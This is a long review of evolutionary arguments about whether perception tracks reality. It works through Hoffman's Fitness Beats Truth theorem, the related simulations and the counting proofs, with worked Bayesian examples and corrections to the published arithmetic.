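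So most of the ordered map's lead over this rival comes from the freedom to respond differently on different bark, and very little comes from order. The same freedom would not help the beetle with one top-ranked smell for both peaks, because among trees with dark bark, the best ones and some that are almost worthless smell identical to it. Martínez's model is good evidence that an animal with two uses for a percept needs to tell the best cases for one use from the best cases for the other, but weaker evidence that its percepts must follow the order of the world.

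### Payoffs that change over time

In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (2021), Angelucci, Fano and colleagues argue that a changing environment favours perception that is at least partly accurate. They imagine sparrows that tend to catch the bigger worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and a sparrow then needs more of them for the same meal. A sparrow whose percepts follow the old payoffs still treats the old number of worms as ideal, while one that perceives the worms themselves can move to where they are bigger or more plentiful.

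Angelucci and colleagues' first model has two features of the environment, *x* and *y*, that rise and fall at different rates. The payoff is *x* + *y* − *xy*/*I*, where *I* is a constant, and a larger *I* means the two features interact less. The realist animal perceives *x* and *y* and estimates the payoff as *x* + *y*, which is slightly wrong. The interface animal starts with the right payoff but never changes its estimate. Angelucci and colleagues state that the realist's estimate is closer at all times after the start.

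Their formulas do not quite support this. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 1 and *I* is 10. The true payoff is then 1.9, so the interface animal has no error and the realist is wrong by 0.1. The realist becomes the more accurate of the two only once *x* + *y* falls below 1.9, and it becomes less accurate again whenever both features return close to their starting values.

A more serious problem is that the model compares an animal whose perception is slightly inaccurate with an interface animal that perceives nothing. The interface animal's estimate stays the same whatever happens around it, whereas an animal with one of Hoffman's payoff maps would see a different colour when the amount of a resource changed enough. The sparrow example is a better argument, because a map of the old payoffs may give the same colour to numbers of worms that the bird now needs to tell apart.

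In the second model, an environment has *N* features that can change, and an animal keeps track of *K* of them. Each generation brings *f* harmful changes. The animal fails to notice a share 1 − *K*/*N* of these, and each one it misses reduces its fitness by *w*. Gathering the information reduces fitness by *Kc*/(*N* − *K*), where *c* is a constant, so knowing nearly everything is extremely expensive. The population then survives longest when

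*K* = *N*(1 − √(*c*/*fw*)).

If *c* equals *w*, it is best to track half of the features when there are 4 harmful changes in each generation, and 90% of them when there are 100 such changes. This supports the idea that information with no present use can be valuable in an unstable world. But the animals in the model differ only in how many features they know about, not in how truthfully they perceive them, so the model does not test accurate perception against an interface. Angelucci and colleagues describe their modelling as a sketch that needs further development.

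The simulations by Berke and colleagues provide better evidence about change, although their purpose was to study multiple goals. Each agent makes only 100 choices, so in the runs with 2,000 goals it meets at most 100 of them, and its offspring meet mostly different ones. Ordered maps do best under these conditions, provided that each agent knows the payoffs for its current goal. The runs don't test the harder problem of discovering new payoffs by trial and error.

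Berke and colleagues published their code and data, so other researchers can build on their simulations. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues report that Mattes used the code and data in *The case against The case against reality* (*Biological Theory*, 2026). They cite Mattes's article, together with the work on sparrows, as research on environmental change.

### Order, separation and resemblance

The simulations by Berke and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that people perceive the world "as it is, after all". The winning agents cannot tell amounts from 1 to 5 apart, because they see them all as one colour. The colours also do not resemble the amounts, and maps with red for small amounts were as common as maps with green for them. This still counts as veridical perception in the interface debate, because the map preserves the order of the amounts.

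The agents only work out what each colour is worth for the current goal, and do not use the order of the colours. Selection has grouped neighbouring amounts together because they have similar payoffs for most goals. If payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no map to do better than any other.

If the 11 amounts were renumbered at random and each kept its payoffs, the same agents would win, because neither their choices nor their mutations depend on the numbers. But most of the winning maps would count as unordered by the new numbers. So selection with many goals favours maps that group together things with similar payoffs across those goals. Such a map matches the order of the world only where payoffs follow that order.

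Having several goals can also make an animal distinguish more states when the states have no order. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues studied a world of four states, each labelled with two digits. In that world, an agent that must name only the left-hand digit needs two percepts, but one that must name either digit on request needs four, one for each state, to avoid all mistakes. The percepts could be any four colours, matched to the states in any way. *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that develops a mathematical theory of such cases, uses the term "ecological veridicality" for keeping exactly the distinctions that an organism's tasks require.

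Hoffman and Singh conjectured that serving more goals would not increase the information that percepts carry about the world. The simulations by Berke and colleagues are consistent with this if information is measured in bits. A map that colours 5 amounts red and 6 green carries just under one bit about the amount, if all amounts are equally common, whether the green amounts are all at one end or on both sides of the red ones. Having more goals changed which amounts shared a colour, but not how much information the colours carried about the amount. If the conjecture is about preserving the structure of the world, however, these simulations are a clear counterexample.

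Supporters of the interface theory can also say that the winning maps are still interfaces, because selection chose them for their payoffs. Berke and colleagues agree. Singh and Prakash had maintained that no veridical perception can compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. Their claim remains true if an ordered map can itself be such an interface, but then it gives no reason to expect that human percepts fail to preserve the order of the world. Hoffman's strict interface requires that failure. Hoffman and colleagues allowed that an interface might preserve structure by coincidence, but a coincidence would not occur in 97% of runs.

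A realist can also ask why payoffs for so many different goals follow the same order. The obvious answer is that they all depend on something real that varies in that order. Salt affects a frog's eggs, its food and its own body in different ways, but all three effects depend on how much salt is in the water. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of payoffs in the actual world, but the simulations cannot confirm it because their programmers chose both the amounts and the payoffs.

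## The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

A simulation covers only the world its programmer builds, so Hoffman and his co-authors wanted a result for almost any world and any payoffs. Their 2017 preprint, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues), compares an organism that works out what is probably in front of it with one that works out only what it can expect to gain. They argue that the second does at least as well and usually better, so natural selection does not favour veridical perception.

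### Two ways of choosing

Many vision scientists treat seeing as a kind of inference. The image on the retina is flat, and many different scenes could have produced it, so the visual system has to work out which scene is most likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a world state *w* once the organism has a percept *x*:

P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*x*)

P(*w*) is the prior, the probability of the state before the organism looks. P(*x* | *w*) is the likelihood, the probability that this state would cause this percept. The result, P(*w* | *x*), is the posterior. Suppose a patch of shading could come equally well from a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The likelihoods are the same, so the state with the higher prior also has the higher posterior. People seem to assume that light comes from overhead, so they see a bump.

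The state with the highest posterior is called the maximum a posteriori estimate. An organism that always guesses this state will be right as often as its percepts allow.

The theorem concerns two organisms that use different strategies to choose among territories. Both have the same perceptual map, priors and fitness function, and know all three.

- **Truth** finds the most probable world state behind each percept and looks up the payoff of that state. It chooses the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
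- **Fitness-only** takes every state that could have caused a percept and averages their payoffs, weighting each by its posterior probability. It chooses the percept with the highest average.

Fitness-only chooses the percept with the largest *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the sum of *f*(*w*) × P(*w* | *x*) over all states *w*, and *f* is the fitness function. Despite their names, both strategies choose by payoff, but they differ in how much of the posterior they use.

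### Three foods and two percepts

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts, here called red and green. Each food can look either colour.

| Food | Payoff | Prior | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The probability that an item looks red is (1/4 × 1/7) + (3/4 × 3/7) + (1/4 × 3/7), or 13/28. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item that looks red is food 2 is (3/4 × 3/7) ÷ (13/28), or 9/13. The same calculation gives 1/13 for food 1 and 3/13 for food 3. An item that looks green is food 1 with probability 1/5, food 2 with probability 1/5 and food 3 with probability 3/5.

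Truth therefore takes red items for food 2 and green items for food 3. Food 2 has the higher payoff, 4 against 3, so Truth chooses red. Fitness-only compares the averages:

- Red: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5
- Green: (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6

It chooses green and gains 1.6 more on average.

Truth guesses correctly 64% of the time, and no other way of guessing from these percepts would be right more often. It loses because a green item has a one-in-five chance of being the best food, and Truth ignores that chance once it has settled on food 3. The result also depends on how much the best food is worth. If food 1 were worth less than 7, red would have the higher average and both organisms would choose it.

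### From one choice to a population

To see which strategy would spread, Prakash and colleagues have two organisms compete for territories. If both want the same one, each has an even chance of getting it, and the other takes its second choice. Four average payoffs then matter. With one red and one green item on offer, the foods in the example give these values:

| | Against Fitness-only | Against Truth |
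|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only receives | *a* = 5.8 | *b* = 6.6 |
| Truth receives | *c* = 5 | *d* = 5.8 |

Two organisms with the same strategy want the same colour, so each averages 5.8, halfway between 5 and 6.6. When two organisms with different strategies meet, each gets the colour it wants.

The replicator equation describes what happens in a very large population where organisms meet at random. If *p* is the share of organisms that use Fitness-only, the share changes at the rate

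d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)) − (*cp* + *d*(1 − *p*))].

The part in square brackets is Fitness-only's average payoff minus Truth's. In the example it equals 0.8 whatever the mix of the two strategies, so the share of Fitness-only always grows. If organisms leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, that share rises from 1% to 99% in under 70 generations.

More generally, Fitness-only takes over if *a* is at least as large as *c* and *b* is at least as large as *d*, with at least one of them larger. Truth takes over if both inequalities are reversed. If each strategy does better than the other when rare, the two coexist. If each does better when common, the outcome depends on the starting mix.

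Chance matters more in a finite population. Without selection, a single newcomer's descendants take over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*, so selection favours a strategy if it raises that probability above 1/*N*. Selection favours Fitness-only at any population size if *a* and *b* are both larger than *c*, and *b* is also larger than *d*. When selection is weak and the population is large, it is enough that *a* is larger than *c* and *b* is larger than *d*.

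### The proof

Prakash and colleagues state the theorem as a probability. Over all possible fitness functions and priors, they write, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of percepts. This comes to one half for 5 percepts, 78% for 10 and 98% for 100.

The proof begins by showing that the percept Truth picks cannot have a higher average payoff than the one Fitness-only picks. Fitness-only by definition picks the percept with the highest average payoff, and Truth picks from the same percepts. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem circular because it amounts to the claim that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. That is a fair description of this step. The theorem establishes more only if it also shows how often Fitness-only is strictly better.

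If the two strategies have different favourites, payoff *a* is larger than *c* and *b* is larger than *d*, as in the example, so Fitness-only takes over. If they have the same favourite, Prakash and colleagues find that *b* may be smaller than *d*, and they leave these cases out of the probability.

They did not need to do this. The problem arises because their formula always gives Fitness-only its second choice when it competes with Truth for the same territory, although they had assumed that each organism gets the territory half the time. With an even chance, *b* is the average of the two highest expected payoffs, and *d* cannot exceed that average. Fitness-only therefore never does worse than Truth in these contests, even when both prefer the same territory, so this part of the theorem is stronger than they thought.

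### Counting the cases

The probability rests on a counting mistake. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the strategies to choose the same percept. They divide this by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, their figure for the number of ways to pair percepts, and get 2/(*n* − 1) as the probability that the choices match. Subtracting this from 1 gives (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

But *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* percepts, so it excludes every case in which the strategies choose the same one. With two percepts, the formula gives a probability of 2 that the strategies agree, which is impossible. With three, it gives a probability of 1. If each strategy can choose any of *n* percepts, there are *n*² combinations, of which *n* match, so the proportion is 1/*n*.

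The corrected figure seems to favor Fitness-only even more, but it is the right probability only if every combination is equally likely. That would be a strange assumption, because both strategies use the same posterior and the same payoffs. The most probable state is one of the states that Fitness-only averages over, and often the one with the most weight.

The clearest case is an organism whose percepts each have only one possible cause. That cause has a posterior probability of 1, so the average payoff equals the payoff of the most probable state, and the two strategies always agree. For an organism with 100 such percepts, Fitness-only should strictly dominate for at least 98% of fitness functions and priors according to the theorem, but it actually does so for none of them.

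Prakash and colleagues could exclude this case by requiring each percept to have many causes, which is realistic for animals with limited senses. Their general setting allows infinitely many world states and only finitely many percepts. How often the strategies agree would then depend on how payoffs vary among each percept's causes.

Suppose a percept has *m* causes with almost equal probabilities and independent payoffs. The correlation between the most probable state's payoff and the average payoff is then 1/√*m*, or 0.5 for 4 causes and 0.1 for 100. With many causes, Truth's choice is nearly random with respect to the averages. It would match Fitness-only's choice about one time in *n*, so the published bound would hold easily.

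Suppose that each percept covers a range of neighbouring amounts and that payoffs change gradually with the amount. The payoff of the most probable amount is then close to the average for the range. The strategies may still lead to different choices, but Truth loses little when they do. More percepts make the ranges narrower and the difference smaller, whereas Prakash and colleagues report the opposite trend.

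The proof allows payoffs of the first kind because it places almost no limits on the fitness function, which may jump at every point. In a handbook chapter, Hoffman describes the theorem as covering an infinitely large class of generically chosen worlds. But an infinite class can still leave out worlds like the one animals live in, where 50 berries are usually worth about as much as 51.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) defend a similar choice for some related theorems. They argue that anyone who gives certain fitness functions more weight must explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can. But treating all functions alike is also a choice of weights. The reason to prefer gradual payoffs comes from how food, water and heat affect bodies, not from the logic of selection. Hoffman might answer that these observations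 describe only our interface, but then he could not use them to argue that payoffs with a peak are common.

The count and the bound both come from the 2017 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), still includes the claim that Fitness-only's dominance increases with the number of percepts. A 2023 psychology article, *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework*, repeats the bound unchanged. A different count could correct the arithmetic, but percepts with a single cause would still be a problem, because that problem follows from the definitions of the two strategies. Any version of the theorem that uses those definitions needs a condition on how many causes percepts have.

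### Choosing is not perceiving

The theorem has a more basic difficulty, which would remain even if the count were perfect. It compares two ways of choosing, but both organisms have the same perceptual map, so the map stays the same whichever one wins. In the example, food 1 looks green to both of them three quarters of the time.

The players in the 2010 games had different perceptual maps but chose in the same way, the reverse of the theorem's setup. Each percept of the Truth player in those games had only one cause, so that player already chose as Fitness-only would. It has little in common with the theorem's Truth strategy except the name. *Between Interface and Truth* blurs this difference when it describes the theorem as a win for fitness-tuned encodings over faithful ones.

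An organism can follow the Fitness-only rule and still perceive veridically. Berke and colleagues simulated agents that followed this rule for each goal, and when the agents had many goals, they still evolved ordered maps. The rule's success is therefore not evidence against veridical perception in the sense of preserving order.

Prakash and colleagues do call the strategies perceptual, describing each as the shared map followed by a second map that relabels the percepts from best to worst. In the example, Truth gives its first label to red, and Fitness-only gives its first label to green. But relabelling does not change which foods an organism can tell apart. Truth also ranks its guesses by payoff, so its labels are no more likely than Fitness-only's to match an order in the world.

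The losing strategy, Truth, also departs from Bayesian decision theory. Jessica (2025) sets out the standard account in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post on a statistics blog. A decision-maker starts with a prior, receives a signal, updates to a posterior and picks the action with the highest expected utility. With payoffs as utilities, this is exactly Fitness-only. Truth discards most of the posterior before choosing. A weather forecaster who put the chance of rain at 40% would, by Truth's method, plan for a dry day however bad it would be to get soaked.

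Fitness-only, as the theorem defines it, also uses more information about the world than Truth does. Truth needs only the most probable food for a green item, while Fitness-only calculates 6.6 from the accurate probability of each of the three foods, without guessing which one the item is.

A commenter on Leiter's blog credited the philosopher Christopher Peacocke with the example of prey that are safer if predators look closer than they are. The difference between perceiving and choosing matters here too, because an animal that saw the distance correctly and ran anyway would survive just as well. The advantage of caution is therefore no reason to expect false perception unless something prevents the animal from choosing cautiously.

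### How the authors defend the comparison

Prakash and colleagues chose the most probable state because vision scientists often do and because it has the best chance of being exactly right. That makes it a reasonable opponent for Fitness-only in the eyes of anyone who thinks guessing correctly is what counts. They acknowledge that other estimates exist, such as the mean of the posterior, which minimises squared error. Some of these accurate estimates would do better against Fitness-only. If the payoff rises in a straight line with the amount of food, the payoff of the average amount equals the average payoff, so an organism that chose by the mean would always tie with Fitness-only.

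They also distinguish a fitness function from the loss function Bayesian statisticians use to score estimates. A loss depends on how far the estimate is from the truth, while a food's payoff depends on the food and not on what the organism believes about it. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't justify Truth as a model of Bayesian choice, because a utility function can depend on the action and the state, just as a payoff does.

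Hoffman and Singh had already accepted much of this in 2012. They wrote that their framework includes Bayesian decision theory but reinterprets it as a way to evaluate expected fitness, not to estimate truth. So the two sides agree on the calculation but disagree about what the probabilities describe. Vision scientists take them to be probabilities of real scenes, while Hoffman and Singh think the inference takes place in a space of representations that need not share any structure with the objective world.

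The journal abstract states the result on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. The authors adopt this assumption from their opponents, show that the truth-seeking strategy loses, and conclude that the assumption was misguided. But the Fitness-only strategy also relies on this assumption, since it averages over the posterior for world states, so its win is no reason to reject the assumption.

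They also consider the objection that if organisms average over many possible states, people should see a blur and not one definite scene. They answer that a definite experience does not show that the visual system has estimated the objective world, because inference within the space of representations usually produces a single interpretation. That may be so, but the theorem contains no such space, so it does not support this part of their theory.

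Their best defence is that an organism could follow the Fitness-only rule without calculating any posterior. It could eat many red and green items, remember that green ones were worth more on average, and never learn that there are three foods. Selection could even make the preference innate. In a stable environment with one kind of choice, this animal would do as well as a perfect statistician. The theorem illustrates well how little an animal may need to know to make good choices, but it doesn't show that knowing more would hurt.

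### Bees, bats and movement through space

In *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, Worden (2024) accepts that animals evolve to maximise expected fitness, and argues that this is why they need an accurate model of space. He wrote a program that uses what a flying bee sees or a bat hears to calculate the best estimate of where objects are.

The bee can see the direction of a flower in one glance, but not its distance. As the bee flies, it sees the flower along different lines, which nearly cross at the flower's position. The bat gets an object's distance from the delay of an echo, which places the object somewhere on a sphere around the bat. The change in pitch caused by the bat's flight gives an angle, which narrows the sphere to a circle, and circles from successive moments nearly meet at the object. Both methods assume that most objects stay still while the animal moves.

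Worden objects that the theorem covers only one simple choice, which territory to take, and that a shortcut is enough for that. An animal that flies, grasps or throws has to choose a long series of muscle forces that all depend on where things are. Storing a separate shortcut for each movement would be impractical, so the animal does better with one model of space for all of them. Worden adds that distorting this model would never help the animal detect moving objects and would always make it worse at controlling its limbs. He concludes that for this use of vision, "fitness needs truth". He allows that the theorem may apply to simple categories, such as whether something is a suitable mate.

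He is right that the theorem is limited, since its fitness function holds for only one organism, in one condition, with one kind of action. His positive claim has less support. The program shows how a bee or a bat could locate objects, but it does not make accurate and distorted models compete. His evidence that real animals come close to the best possible estimate is mostly informal. For example, he cites how easily a tiny insect lands on an uneven surface.

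A distorted model could also guide the same movements if the commands to the muscles corrected for the distortion. The animal must keep the information about positions, but its model doesn't have to look like space. Worden argues that with a faithful model, the animal doesn't have to correct for distortion in every kind of movement. This is plausible, but it is only an argument about efficiency. And since he puts his bee in a three-dimensional world, the program cannot show that objective reality is spatial.

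His view holds even if the Truth strategy loses. He notes that the best model for an animal with many choices uses average values within the most probable region rather than the single most probable state, so it still keeps the geometry of the scene.

### When payoffs change

Prakash and colleagues anticipate the objection that their fitness function stays fixed while real payoffs change. They reply that both strategies face the same fitness function at any given moment, so the inequality between them still holds. This is correct if organisms know the current payoffs, as the theorem assumes.

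It does not hold for an animal that has learned only which colour has the higher average payoff. Suppose food 1 spoils and its payoff falls from 20 to 0. The average payoff of green items drops to 2.6, and that of red items to about 3.5. An organism that knows the new payoffs and the probability of each food behind each colour can recalculate and switch to red at once. An animal that remembers only the old averages, 5 for red and 6.6 for green, will keep choosing green until it has had enough bad meals to learn otherwise. Until then it does worse than the Truth strategy, which was already choosing red.

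So the reply about changing payoffs is in tension with the defence that an animal needs only averages. To adjust immediately when payoffs change, an organism has to track world states, or at least the distinctions among them that may come to matter. If it ignores those distinctions, it has to relearn by trial and error.

A commenter on Leiter (2019), in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, made the related point that curiosity should become more valuable as payoffs become less certain. The theorem leaves out this benefit because it assumes that organisms always know what everything is worth.

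## Proofs about which distinctions perception keeps

The Fitness Beats Truth theorem assumes that both organisms have the same perceptual map, so it cannot show which map natural selection would favour. Other proofs deal with the map itself. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, by Prakash, Fields and colleagues, argues that selection favours percepts that preserve a structure of the world only if payoffs also preserve that structure, and proves that almost no payoff functions do.

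A payoff function preserves order if payoffs never fall, or never rise, as the amount of a resource increases. Prakash, Fields and colleagues imagine a creature that eats a resource called stuph and sees only two shades of grey. If a medium amount is best, as in the earlier games with peaked payoffs, the creature does better when medium amounts look light and both extremes look dark, even though this scrambles the order of the amounts.

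The example depends on there being only two shades. With three shades ordered from dark to light, the creature could see medium amounts as mid-grey and eat whatever looked mid-grey. It would feed as well as the creature with scrambled percepts. So a payoff function that does not preserve order puts ordered percepts at a disadvantage only when percepts are scarce or take many resources to produce.

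### Counting payoff functions

Suppose a pool has four possible depths and each depth has a payoff of 0 or 1. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible payoff functions. Prakash, Fields and colleagues count only functions that reach the highest payoff for at least one state, because otherwise no strategy could ever earn it. This removes (0,0,0,0) and leaves 15. Seven of them preserve order:

(0,0,0,1), (0,0,1,1), (0,1,1,1), (1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0).

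With *n* states and *m* possible payoffs, the total is *mⁿ* − (*m* − 1)*ⁿ*. The formula for the number that preserve order is twice the number of ways to choose *m* − 1 things from *n* + *m* − 2. For the pool, this gives 8 instead of 7 because it counts (1,1,1,1) twice, once as never rising and once as never falling. This overcount makes no difference in large worlds.

The share falls because each extra depth roughly doubles the total number of functions but adds only two that preserve order. The table also counts functions with a single peak away from both ends, such as (0,1,1,0).

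| States | All functions counted | Order-preserving | Single peak in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 21 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 39 | 171 |

Functions that preserve order remain rare when more payoffs are allowed. With ten states and ten payoffs, about 1 function in 67,000 preserves order. Prakash, Fields and colleagues prove that the share approaches zero as the number of states grows, even if the number of payoffs grows with it. They conclude that the probability of perceiving order veridically is zero.

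### Are all payoff functions equally likely?

That conclusion treats every payoff function as equally likely. Prakash, Fields and colleagues defend this as the unbiased choice, but their own examples count against it. They point out that people can live only where oxygen makes up between 19.5% and 23.5% of the air, and that blood sugar and ultraviolet light also have a safe middle range. These payoffs have a single peak, and the table shows that single-peaked functions also become rare, falling to about 1 in 6,000 with 20 states. If rarity in this count were a reason to think that a kind of payoff does not occur in nature, it would rule out the payoff for oxygen as well as payoffs that always increase with the amount of a resource.

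As with the Fitness Beats Truth theorem, most of the functions covered jump up and down erratically, so the examples from biology come from a tiny and unusual subset of them.

Some human percepts do preserve order. Within the range of human hearing, sounds with a larger pressure amplitude sound louder. For a tone of 3,000 hertz, loudness grows roughly as amplitude to the power 0.67, so doubling the amplitude makes the tone sound about 1.6 times as loud. Prakash, Fields and colleagues reply that this is a match between two kinds of human measurement, made with instruments and with ears, rather than between a percept and objective reality. But they apply their argument about payoffs to oxygen, which people also know through measurement. If the argument implies that percepts scramble the order of measured quantities, it is wrong about loudness.

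They consider the more moderate objection that many payoff functions nearly preserve order, so the percepts they produce might nearly preserve it too. They answer that such functions also come close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have. This is a good answer for a single payoff function. The payoffs (1,2,4,3) nearly follow the order of the four depths, but they exactly follow an order in which the two deepest are swapped. The answer is weaker for an animal with many goals, because a false order that suits one goal will rarely suit the others. Berke and colleagues' simulations had this result.

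Prakash, Fields and colleagues prove similar theorems for three other structures:

- **Rearrangements.** With as many payoffs as states, a function passes this test if it gives every state a different payoff, in any order, or gives them all the same one. So (2,5,1,4,3) passes. The test has little to do with whether an apple looks symmetrical, which is one of their examples.
- **Rotations.** Here they treat payoffs like hours on a clock, so that one step up from the highest payoff leads back to the lowest. Reproductive payoffs do not behave like this. An animal may still benefit from seeing which way something is turning.
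- **Probabilities.** They conclude that the probabilities of events in experience are not informative about those of events in the world. Yet Hoffman and colleagues had required even interface strategies to maintain a systematic link between the two. The theorem also excludes worlds in which every set of states counts as an event, where all payoff functions pass.

### The Invention of Space-Time theorem

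The 2015 article by Hoffman and colleagues includes a different kind of result, which they call the Invention of Space-Time theorem. According to this theorem, perceiving space-time and objects does not entail that objective reality has that structure.

A device with four internal states illustrates the point. Pressing a button moves it to the next state, or from the last back to the first, and its screen shows an arrow pointing north, east, south or west. A person who presses the button sees the arrow turn, but would be wrong to deduce that there is a compass needle inside, because nothing in the device needs to point anywhere or turn. Something in it must record the position in the cycle, though, or the arrow would not turn so regularly.

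The theorem therefore shows that we cannot deduce the structure of the world from the structure of experience. It does not show that the world lacks that structure, or even that this is likely. Wet streets do not prove that it rained, because a water main may have burst, but they are still evidence of rain. A physicalist can accept the theorem and still argue that objects in space are the best explanation of what people see.

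The theorem also does not depend on evolution, so a sceptic could make the same point about a mind that had never been under natural selection. It shows only that perception need not match reality. Hoffman and his co-authors go further when they write that space-time is a desktop and that physical objects are icons. For the stronger claim that perception does not match reality, they rely on their arguments about selection, including the count of payoff functions.

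### One set of percepts for many tasks

The count treats each payoff function separately. In *Between Interface and Truth*, the 2026 preprint that introduced the term "ecological veridicality", Giulio Dalla Riva asks what happens when one perceptual map has to serve many payoff functions. As in Berke and colleagues' simulations, only the animal's response to a percept can change from task to task.

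Each task has its own payoff function. The animal uses its percept to estimate the payoff for the current task, and its best estimate is the average payoff of all the states that produce that percept. Dalla Riva measures how well a map works by its risk, which is the average squared error of these estimates over all states and tasks.

The risk depends on which states look alike and how much they differ in payoff. For two states *w*₁ and *w*₂, the average squared task difference is

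σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = the average of (*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))² over all tasks *f*,

with more weight for tasks that are more frequent or matter more. If this number is zero, the two states have the same payoff in every task that carries any weight, and the animal loses nothing by confusing them.

Dalla Riva proves that the risk is zero if and only if the map never merges two states whose σ² is above zero. This is because a single estimate cannot be right for two states that look the same but have different payoffs in some task. The estimate is always exact if all the states behind each percept have equal payoffs in every task.

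A hypothetical wading bird lives in a pool with four equally common depths, numbered 1 to 4 from shallowest to deepest. It can feed at depths 2 and 3, so its feeding payoffs are (0,1,1,0). It can escape from a hawk by diving at depths 3 and 4, so its escape payoffs are (0,0,1,1). Feeding alone requires only two percepts, one for depths 2 and 3 and another for depths 1 and 4. Escape alone also requires two, one for depths 1 and 2 and another for depths 3 and 4.

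A bird that both feeds and escapes needs four percepts, one for each depth. Its payoffs, written as (feeding, escape), are (0,0) at depth 1, (1,0) at depth 2, (1,1) at depth 3 and (0,1) at depth 4. No two depths have the same pair, so merging any two causes mistakes in at least one task. If the tasks are equally frequent, σ² is 1 between depths 1 and 3 and between depths 2 and 4, and 1/2 for every other pair of depths, including the shallowest and deepest.

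This happens even if no payoff function preserves order. Suppose the second task had payoffs (0,1,0,1) instead. Neither function would then preserve the order of the depths, but the bird would still need all four percepts. So even if most payoff functions don't preserve order, an animal whose tasks involve several of them may still need to keep all the distinctions.

The assumption that all payoff functions are equally likely even makes the loss of distinctions less likely. A world with 100 states and 100 possible payoffs has 4,950 pairs of states. A randomly chosen function gives the same payoff to both states in about 50 of those pairs. With two such functions, only about half a pair on average would match on both. An animal with two or three random tasks would therefore need a separate percept for almost every state.

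With only one task, a map that merges states with equal payoffs and a map that keeps every state separate both have zero risk. Selection then favors the merged map only if percepts are limited or use up resources, the same condition as in the example of the grey shades.

### When there are too few percepts

Real animals cannot have a percept for every state. Dalla Riva shows that when the number of percepts is limited, the best map merges the states whose differences matter least, taking into account how common the states are.

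If the bird has only two percepts and both tasks are equally frequent, a map for feeding and a map for escape each have a risk of 1/8. But if the bird feeds three times as often as it escapes, the feeding map has a risk of 1/16 and the escape map has a risk of 3/16. The better map, for feeding, gives the shallowest and deepest water the same appearance, as Hoffman's interface strategy would. So a second task does not guarantee ordered percepts when one task matters much more than the other.

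Dalla Riva also simulated evolution with 11 states and 11 percepts, in populations of 500 agents over 5,000 generations. When every pair of states differed substantially across the tasks, about 63% of agents ended with a separate percept for each state. When some pairs hardly differed, almost none did. Agents that confused nearly equivalent states lost so little fitness that mutations produced this confusion faster than selection removed it. A population can therefore miss many real differences while making very few seriously harmful mistakes.

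The theorem's standard is stricter than good action requires, because any error in the estimated payoff counts. A hungry animal deciding only whether to eat an apple can act perfectly without telling a good apple from an excellent one, though it needs that distinction when it must choose between them.

### What information is worth

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states. The bird's escape and feeding tasks have the same payoffs as their tasks of naming the left-hand digit and saying whether the two digits differ. The table gives the best possible scores they found for some groupings, restated for the bird, along with Dalla Riva's measure of risk. A score is the percentage of depths at which the bird correctly judges whether the payoff is 0 or 1.

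| Depths that look alike | Bits kept | Feeding score | Escape score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1/4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.81 | 75% | 75% | 1/6 |
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 1/8 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 1/16 |
| None | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The map with 1.5 bits does worse at feeding than one of the maps with 1 bit, which is the mismatch between information and accuracy described earlier. The reverse was more common. Across all pairs of groupings and seven ways of scoring them, the map with more information had the higher best score in 296 of 735 comparisons, and the map with less information had it in 60. The rest were ties in score or in information. Adding distinctions without removing any never lowered a score.

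A penalty for gathering information can reverse this result. Suppose each bit lowers the bird's score by a certain number of percentage points, and the bird wants the best average score over both tasks after the penalty. If the penalty is less than about 21 points per bit, the bird should distinguish all four depths. Between 21 and 31 points, it should pick out one depth and treat the other three alike. Above 31 points, it should not look at all. If the bird only had to escape, its one useful bit would be worth getting at a penalty of up to 50 points.

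Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found the same limit of about 31 points when they compared seeing nothing with picking out one state in a single task. Their energy figures are hypothetical, so they do not measure how much energy perception uses. But they do separate two reasons why a map with less information can win. It may keep more useful distinctions, or it may use less energy.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, studied this trade-off in much larger worlds. Lossy compression saves storage by permanently discarding some detail, as many image formats do. They assigned a penalty to each way of mistaking one state for another. The penalty is large for mistaking a tiger for a bush, but may be almost zero for mistaking a tiger for a lion. They then calculated the fewest bits an organism needs to keep its average penalty below a chosen limit.

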